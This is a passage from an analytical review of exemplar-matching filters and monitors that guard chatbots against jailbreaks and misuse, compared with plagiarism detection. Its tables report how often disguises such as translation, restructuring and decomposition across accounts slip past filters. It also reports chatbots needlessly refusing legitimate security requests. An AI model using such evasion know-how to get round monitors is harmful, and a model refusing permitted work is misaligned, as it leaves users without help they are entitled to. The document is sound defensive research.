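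On the main dataset, the monitor found 95.9% of the jailbreaks that produced harmful answers, at a 1% false alarm rate. The retrained detector did better on that dataset, but the monitor did better on two jailbreak strategies that were absent from it.

| Share of successful attacks found | Monitor | Retrained detector |
|---|---|---|
| First unseen strategy | 51% | 10% |
| Second unseen strategy | 79% | 14% |

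The detector is a trained guard and doesn't match requests to stored exemplars, yet it still missed 86% to 90% of these attacks, so training on examples doesn't remove the problem of coverage. The monitor acts only after the chatbot has produced a harmful answer, which makes it better suited to finding new exemplars than to blocking requests. Even then, it would shorten the time during which a new attack works but wouldn't stop its first use.

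### Using a match as advice

A filter can also give its nearest examples to a language model and let the model decide how to answer. *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that stores 50,000 harmful requests, each with a safe response. For every new request, the software finds the most similar stored requests, usually four, and adds them and their safe responses to the chatbot's instructions.

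The team simulated the discovery of new attacks by adding 100 examples of each of three strategies. The table gives attack success rates averaged over three chatbots. The middle column is for a defence that shows the chatbot the same examples every time.

| Strategy | No defence | Fixed examples | Retrieved examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into Marathi | 13.3% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Second strategy | 53.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
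| Third strategy | 58.3% | 20.3% | 9.7% |

Retrieval clearly helped with the second and third strategies. Once the store held 8 to 16 examples of either strategy, the software nearly always retrieved examples of the right one. Yet a fifth of attacks using the second strategy still succeeded. The software retrieved the right examples less often for translation attacks, but none of those attacks succeeded. Fixed examples worked almost as well against translation, which suggests that any reminder to refuse was nearly enough.

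This approach should do less damage when a match is wrong, because the chatbot can still answer a harmless question that resembles a stored request. Chen and colleagues found little overall effect on tests of coding, mathematics and general knowledge, but those questions look nothing like the stored requests. The method also nearly doubled memory use and lengthened the general-knowledge test from 49 to 81 seconds.

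*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) reports on a similar defence, in which a guard model classifies sets of questions with the help of retrieved examples. The test inputs were paraphrased. A small embedding model trained to match texts by intent gave higher recall than much larger general-purpose ones, whichever guard model used the examples. This agrees with PAN's 2025 results, where the choice of embedding model also made a large difference. But better matching had a limited effect on the largest guard model (14 billion parameters). It caught about 59% of the harmful inputs with retrieved examples and only 62% when the experimenters supplied examples known to have the same intent, so most of its misses came from how it classified the inputs rather than from the search.

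### Nearest neighbours against trained guards

In Galinkin and Sablotny's comparison, a nearest-example lookup missed fewer jailbreaks than a trained random forest but raised more false alarms. They then tested the forest on two outside collections, and it missed 4% of the jailbreaks in one and 81% in the other. The 4% figure probably makes the forest look better than it is, because most of its training jailbreaks came from the same researchers as that collection. PAN's 2025 systems showed the same instability when run on older data. Galinkin and Sablotny didn't test the lookup on the outside collections, so their results don't show whether it would have been steadier.

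Chang and colleagues compared GuardrailAgent with three existing filters, all at their default settings. The table shows the share of jailbreaks aimed at one chatbot that each caught from the prompt alone.

| Filter | Jailbreaks caught | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| GuardrailAgent | 93.1% | 1.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 67.6% | 0.1% |
| PromptGuard | 53.5% | 0.6% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 39.5% | 2.2% |

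This lead is weak evidence for matching. For most of the strategies, the language model's check alone caught nearly all the prompts. The bank also contained examples of some of the strategies in the test, and Llama Guard 4 raised so few false alarms that a lower threshold might have closed part of the gap. Matching was more useful than the language model's check on the two strategies that write each prompt from scratch. An initially empty bank had struggled with those two, so a large bank may compensate for some variety in wording. The full system took an average of 6.8 seconds to check a prompt, so it loses much of the speed that makes matching attractive.

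*Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) tested seven classifiers on the same embeddings, including a vote among the five nearest examples. The researchers report that the filter caught 95.9% of harmful prompts. At its normal threshold, a harm probability of 0.25, it also caught every prompt from two known strategies. For a third strategy, which restructures the request, they had to lower the threshold to 0.03. This fits the prediction that restructuring changes a text's score. Catching such requests this way means blocking anything the filter rates as even 3% likely to be harmful.

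### Is there a fixed order of disguises?

PAN's 2014 detectors all had their lowest recall on summaries, and most detected cyclic translations better than random edits. Testing whether disguises rank similarly for misuse requires giving the same system the same requests in several forms. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) did this with 370 harmful requests and five chatbots in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*. The table shows the share of requests that got a harmful answer.

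| Chatbot | Original English | Cyclic translation | Chinese translation | Mixed Chinese and English | Indirect framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 7.3% | 13.5% | 7.3% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 7.0% | 6.2% | 4.3% | 6.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 13.2% | 15.1% | 15.1% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 14.3% | 7.8% | 6.5% | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 13.8% | 20.0% | 19.2% | 6.8% |

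The most successful disguise varied by chatbot. Translation into Chinese nearly doubled the success rate against GPT-4o-mini and roughly halved it against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Only six of the 20 differences from the original were statistically significant, and most of those were decreases. In a separate test of translated requests in 60 languages, *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports that paraphrased versions succeeded less often than the standard ones against six of seven models.

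These averages understate the risk, however. Different requests succeeded in different forms, so the share that succeeded in at least one form was 3.3 to 12.9 percentage points higher than the share for the most successful single form. Repeated attempts alone did not explain the increase, because no additional request succeeded when Zhou and colleagues sent the original wording five times to two of the chatbots.

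The result also directly tests the formula for repeated attempts. If the five forms had worked independently against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 42% of the requests would have succeeded at least once, but only 28% did. As with the sources that PAN's search programs missed, extra attempts gained less than the formula predicts. The correlation between attempts may be somewhat stronger here than in real use, because three of the four disguises relied on the same translation software.

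Like Zhang and colleagues' tests in ten languages, these results concern chatbots' own refusals, not a filter's decisions. This evidence therefore casts doubt on a universal ranking of disguises, but it doesn't establish the ranking for filters that match requests to known examples.

### Predicted and observed failures

The next table compares the main predictions from plagiarism detection with the direct evidence.

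| Prediction | Direct evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised copies escape more often than close copies | Peng and colleagues' variants; Chang and colleagues' freshly composed prompts | Supported |
| Filters that match surface patterns lose more on disguised text | Peng and colleagues' pattern matching | Direction supported, 90% miss rate untested |
| Length weakens a match | Ronchetti's tests of kNNGuard | Supported for one filter |
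| Recall on one collection doesn't carry over to another | Galinkin and Sablotny's outside tests | Supported for trained classifiers |
| Repeated attempts gain less than independence implies | Zhou and colleagues' five forms | Supported for chatbots' refusals |
| Summaries escape most often | None for filters | Untested |

These experiments support predictions about whether miss rates rise or fall, but none confirms a particular rate, such as the 12% and 59% calculated from the 2014 winner. The results for filters also vary too widely to suggest other rates to use instead. Chang and colleagues' matching stage missed 16% of lightly reworded prompts, while Piet and colleagues' retrained detector missed up to 90% of attacks from an unseen strategy. The figures differ mainly because the bank contained close matches for the reworded prompts, while the detector's training data contained none for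 the unseen attacks.

The largest gap in these tests is that they don't show which kind of disguise weakens filters most. Peng and colleagues' variants often combine several changes, so the effects of rewording, translation and restructuring can't be separated. Ronchetti varied length but not wording, and Chang and colleagues varied wording but not language. Rzepka and colleagues translated requests, but their test can't show whether a bank of harmful examples works across languages. There may be no single ranking of disguises, since it should depend on how a filter measures similarity. Translation should most weaken a filter that compares words, and a long surrounding text should most weaken one that compresses the whole request into a single embedding.

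## Harms that matching cannot cover

The disguises in the plagiarism benchmarks all start from a known text, so a better similarity measure or a larger exemplar bank could catch more of them. Some harmful requests would escape even then. An exemplar-matching filter covers a harmful request only under four conditions:

1. The harm has a precedent in the bank.
2. The harm shows in the text, in features that the similarity measure registers.
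3. A single request contains the harm.
4. The request passes through the filter.

Recall figures from plagiarism detection say something only about requests that meet all four. If a share c of harmful requests does so, and the filter catches a share r of those, then (ignoring lucky matches)

overall recall = c × r.

With the invented mix of disguises, the 2014 PAN winner had a recall of 88%. If 60% of harmful requests met the conditions (also an invented figure), a filter with that recall would catch 53% of all harmful requests. Even perfect matching would catch only 60%.

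### Reused texts and close variants

Jailbreak prompts that circulate online usually meet all four conditions. A bank with one copy of each template in Piet and colleagues' collection could match up to 77% of the jailbreaks in that collection, although real traffic may be less repetitive.

People who adapt their attacks also repeat themselves. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), six testers spent two months trying to get past a monitoring system, making over 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user IDs. They reused variants of the same jailbreaks across accounts, and the system flagged them more often as related attempts accumulated. Six people probably vary their methods less than a large population of attackers would, but the result suggests that changing accounts doesn't by itself hide a familiar prompt.

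Matching also catches some reworded text, as Greiner-Petter and colleagues found with the best embedding model in PAN's 2025 task. Thousands of people may copy one popular jailbreak, so a filter that blocks it and its close variants can prevent a lot of misuse with little computation, even if it doesn't stop anyone determined to get around it.

### New harms and borrowed ideas

Suppose a pupil asks the library's chatbot to write a letter, supposedly from a parent, saying that the dog destroyed an overdue book. The library would like to block this request, but its bank of known misuse contains only homework requests, none of which closely resembles it. Lowering the similarity threshold enough to catch the letter would also block most innocent questions about overdue books.

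The closest counterpart in plagiarism detection is the plagiarism of ideas, where the copy has a source but may share almost no wording with it. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, looked for it in 50 research proposals and papers written by language models. They asked 13 experts to assume plagiarism and search for the sources, then asked the sources' authors to confirm the findings. In 12 of the 50 documents (24%), the method closely matched earlier work or combined large parts of two or three earlier papers without credit. The figure was 36% when cases where the sources' authors didn't reply were included.

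One proposal described a published method step by step but called its "weighted adjacency matrix" a "resonance graph". An automatic check for similar papers had already passed the proposal.

The instructions may have made the experts too ready to find plagiarism. In four cases, source authors lowered the experts' score by two or more points on the five-point scale, and the 24% figure reflects those corrections. The study had no human-written proposals for comparison, so it doesn't show that language models borrow ideas more often than people do.

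To test detectors, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write disguised versions of 480 papers. They tried the last two detectors in the table on only 36 of these, because each submission took manual work.

| Method | Plagiarised proposals detected |
|---|---|
| Language model that receives the source paper | 89% |
| Language model that searches an academic database | 51% to 69% |
| Language model working from memory | 1% to 33% |
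| OpenScholar, a search system with 45 million papers | 0% |
| Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker | 0% |

The ranges cover two language models. Every proposal in the test was plagiarised, so the test could not measure false alarms, and a model that always answered "plagiarised" would have scored 100%. Even so, the drop from 89% to between 51% and 69% suggests that finding the source was harder than recognising the copy. Search worked much better on PAN's merged papers in 2026, but Greiner-Petter and colleagues had selected those papers because they contained recoverable traces.

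A new kind of harm is even harder to catch, because the filter has no known examples of it to match. Neither a better search nor a language model that compares the request with the nearest examples can help.

Checking the chatbot's answers can help, because an answer may be recognisably harmful even when the request resembles nothing in the bank of known examples. Piet and colleagues' monitor used harmful answers to find new jailbreaks. Providers can also study misuse after it happens. Anthropic reports that one such study led it to update its classifiers and extend its probes, which look for signs of misuse in a model's internal activations. Both approaches add known examples, but only after somebody has noticed the harm.

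Output checks have theoretical limits too. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) first considered filters that read only the prompt and run much faster than the model they protect. Their proof assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which are cryptographic puzzles that are quick to write but take a set amount of computation to solve. If such puzzles exist, then for some language models no such filter can distinguish certain harmful prompts from harmless ones, because the filter lacks the time to uncover what the model can.

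Ball and colleagues proved that a filter that also reads the answer can still fail for some models and some definitions of harm, even if it can run for longer than the model. They acknowledge that the models in their proofs behave in contrived ways, and the theorems don't show that such a filter would fail for any chatbot in use. They also point out that an output filter is easy to build when harm is easy to recognise. The difficult cases are answers whose effects are hard to judge, such as a long business plan that cuts costs by quietly excluding certain kinds of customer.

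### Identical words, different purposes

Two pupils each type "Summarise chapter 5 of Treasure Island in 200 words." One missed the lesson and wants to catch up. The other will hand in the summary as homework. The library wants to help the first and refuse the second.

Both pupils' requests get the same score, because the filter calculates it from the text and the bank, which are the same for both. Any threshold therefore blocks both requests or allows both. The same limit applies to a trained classifier or a language model that receives only the text. Blocking at random doesn't help either. A filter that blocked this sentence 30% of the time would stop 30% of the cheating and 30% of the honest study, and at any other rate its recall would still equal its false alarm rate.

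*Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) uses pairs of this kind to study how people react to refusals. It gives the question "What are some effective ways to create fire without matches?" both a malicious motive and an innocent one, preparing for a camping trip.

Asking people to state their purpose changes the text of a request, but anyone can claim an innocent purpose. Chatbots may also treat such statements as suspicious. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) collected 2,390 legitimate requests from a competition in which students defend computer systems against professional attackers. Three chatbots from 2024 refused 12% of them overall.

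| Requests | Refused |
|---|---|
| Without attack-related terms such as "exploit" | 11.2% |
| With attack-related terms | 30.5% |
| Without a statement of authorisation | 11.6% |
| With a statement such as "I'm on the blue team" | 21.8% |
| With both attack-related terms and a statement of authorisation | 50.0% |

Campbell and colleagues sorted the requests by keyword, so the groups may also differ in the tasks they describe. Their evidence on authorisation is better, because removing the authorisation statements from the same set of tasks cut refusals from 21.8% to 13.7%.

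They conclude that the chatbots' refusals depended on how close a request was in meaning to harmful content, not on keywords or intent. A classifier that used the requests' embeddings predicted refusals with an AUROC of 0.83, against 0.57 for one that used only attack-related terms and statements of authorisation. However, the overall refusal rate implies that only about one request in 20 contained the terms, and a feature that rare can't predict most refusals even if it has a strong effect. Among the ten nearest neighbours of a refused request, 33% were also refused, compared with 12% for other requests. Closeness clearly mattered, but two-thirds of a refused request's neighbours were still answered.

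These results concern chatbots' own refusals, and newer models may behave differently. A filter that matches requests to known examples should have at least as much trouble, because a collection of attackers' requests would contain many sentences that defenders also need to write.

A provider can avoid judging purpose by controlling what the answer contains. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes OpenAI's work on training models this way, and says that intent "can be relatively subjective" when a grader has only the prompt. The library's chatbot could answer both pupils with questions about the chapter instead of a finished summary. That would limit cheating, but the honest pupil would get less help.

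Models don't yet adjust their answers consistently to a request's purpose. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tests them with sets of prompts that share a task but differ in whether the purpose expressed is benign, ambiguous or malicious. It found that small changes in the wording of the ambiguous prompts often changed the models' responses.

Access controls add information that the text of a request lacks. If the library gave teachers their own accounts, it could answer the same request differently for a teacher and a pupil. OpenAI's Daybreak programme applies this idea to cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders often need the same help. According to OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, applicants must supply extra identification and explain how they will use the models in their work. OpenAI also considers risk and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity, and it doesn't approve every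 application.

Shao (*OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, 2026) reports that OpenAI first offered GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work announced in November 2026, to a small number of approved customers. OpenAI also trained the model to be more cautious about users' intent, according to Johnson (*OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*, 2026). Such training can help when a conversation reveals the user's purpose, but when two users with different purposes have identical conversations, only information about the users can distinguish them.

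OpenAI says its checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse". An approved user can still act maliciously, and a pupil can borrow a teacher's password. Strict vetting also shuts out honest people who can't easily prove what they do.

### Harms spread over several requests

Someone can split a harmful task into several requests that each look harmless, so a filter finds nothing to match in any of them. The defence is to examine related requests together, including those from different accounts.

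Brown and colleagues built a monitor that does this as requests arrive. A language model first gives each request a suspicion score. The monitor then calculates the request's embedding and adds it to the nearest cluster of earlier requests, or starts a new cluster if none is close enough. When a request is suspicious on its own, or several moderately suspicious ones collect in a cluster, the monitor passes the most suspicious of them together to a language model, which either allows or refuses the latest. The monitor also uses similarity, but it compares requests with one another instead of with known harmful examples.

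The team hid simulated cyberattacks among harmless conversations and compared this monitor with a standard one that judged each conversation separately. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75% | 2.7% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81% to 87% | 2.4% to 3.1% |
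| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 66% | 1.5% |

At other settings, with 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the new monitor caught 85% of the attacks with a false alarm rate of 4.3%. The standard monitor had a false alarm rate of 9.0% when it caught as many. About 99% of requests had almost no extra delay, because the software seldom used the language model for the joint review.

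Combining accounts helps moderately, but the monitor still missed a third of the attacks at the lower false alarm rate. At that rate, it would wrongly refuse something in about 15,000 of every million harmless conversations. Harmful conversations are probably much rarer than one in 100 in practice, and Brown and colleagues found that the advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows. The monitor also depends on related requests having something in common, and it can't connect them with anything the person does on another company's service.

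### Harms that depend on how statements relate

Suppose someone asks a library's chatbot for a poster saying that the library closes at five on Fridays and at one on Saturdays, and a second person asks for the same poster with the times swapped. The two requests contain the same words, so TF-IDF and BM25 give them the same score, and their embeddings are probably very close. But only the first poster is correct, and the second will send people to the library after it has closed. The harm depends on which time is paired with which day, and on the library's real hours.

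Judging whether a passage supports an answer is an analogous task. Embeddings stayed near chance at it in Ronchetti's tests, with an AUROC of 0.46 to 0.56.

Switching to a model that could encode every input whole didn't help, so missing text doesn't explain this. Nearest-neighbour voting doesn't explain it either, because the same kind of vote was almost always right on short inputs when it used a language model's hidden activations. It worked there because the language model had processed the passage and the answer together, with an instruction to check one against the other.

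These figures measure how well supported answers can be told from unsupported ones, which is a different task from finding misuse, so they don't give a miss rate for filters. They do suggest that adding more exemplars wouldn't fix the problem. With separate banks for short and long texts, adding the embedding score to the activation score lowered the AUROC on long inputs from 0.61 to 0.52. Ronchetti recommends switching off embedding matching when checking whether answers are supported.

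A better defence is a language model that reads the statements together and checks them against a reliable source. The library's chatbot could look up the opening hours before it makes the poster. This only works where such a source exists, and long texts are still hard to check because of the dilution described earlier.

### Requests that never reach the filter

A pupil can download an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained parameters, and run it on a home computer. The library's filter never receives the pupil's requests, so it can't catch them however high its recall, and they don't appear in its logs or its measured miss rate.

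Open-weight models are now good enough for this to matter. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes them as extremely useful for various offensive cybersecurity tasks. It cites an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, a Chinese model released in January 2026, about two months after Anthropic's Opus 4.5. Kimi "performs competitively on structured cyber security tasks" against Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, though it was weaker at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

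In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes its explanation that attackers combine widely available hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Attackers who use an open model avoid the provider's filter altogether. Requests sent through a reseller still go to the provider's model, where its filter can still check them, but the provider no longer knows who sent them. Resale therefore weakens access controls and account-level monitoring more than it weakens matching. The NCSC didn't give the share of attacks that used each route, so we can't tell from its report how much misuse bypasses filters.

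Developers can train an open-weight model to refuse harmful requests, but Campbell and colleagues note that attackers can train the refusals away or choose a model without them. Defenders who work within an organisation's rules usually can't do either, so false alarms hinder them but not attackers.

The remaining defence is to protect the target. The NCSC said that ordinary good security practice could prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen, because they exploited familiar weaknesses. The attacks were also easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that future tools might be stealthier. Similarly, a school can make copying harder by having pupils write their book reports in class. Such measures depend on every potential victim taking them, and some harms have no single target to protect.

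### Which condition each harm breaks

The argument about identical texts is a proof, but the results on borrowed ideas and unsupported answers come from other tasks and apply to misuse filters only by analogy.

| Harm | Condition it breaks | Evidence | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| New kind of harm | Precedent in the bank | Two search and checking tools detected none of 36 disguised ideas (Gupta and Pruthi) | Output checks |
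| Harmful purpose in ordinary words | Harm shows in the text | Identical texts always get identical scores; chatbots refused 12% of legitimate security requests (Campbell and colleagues) | Access controls |
| Harm spread over several requests | One request contains the harm | Judging conversations separately caught 55% of simulated attacks, against 66% across accounts (Brown and colleagues) | Monitoring across accounts |
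| Harm in how statements relate | Similarity measure registers the harm | Embedding neighbours scored 0.46 to 0.56 on supported and unsupported answers (Ronchetti) | A language model that checks statements against a source |
| Misuse of an open-weight model | Request passes through the filter | The NCSC linked a rise in attacks partly to open models (Martin) | Protection of the target |
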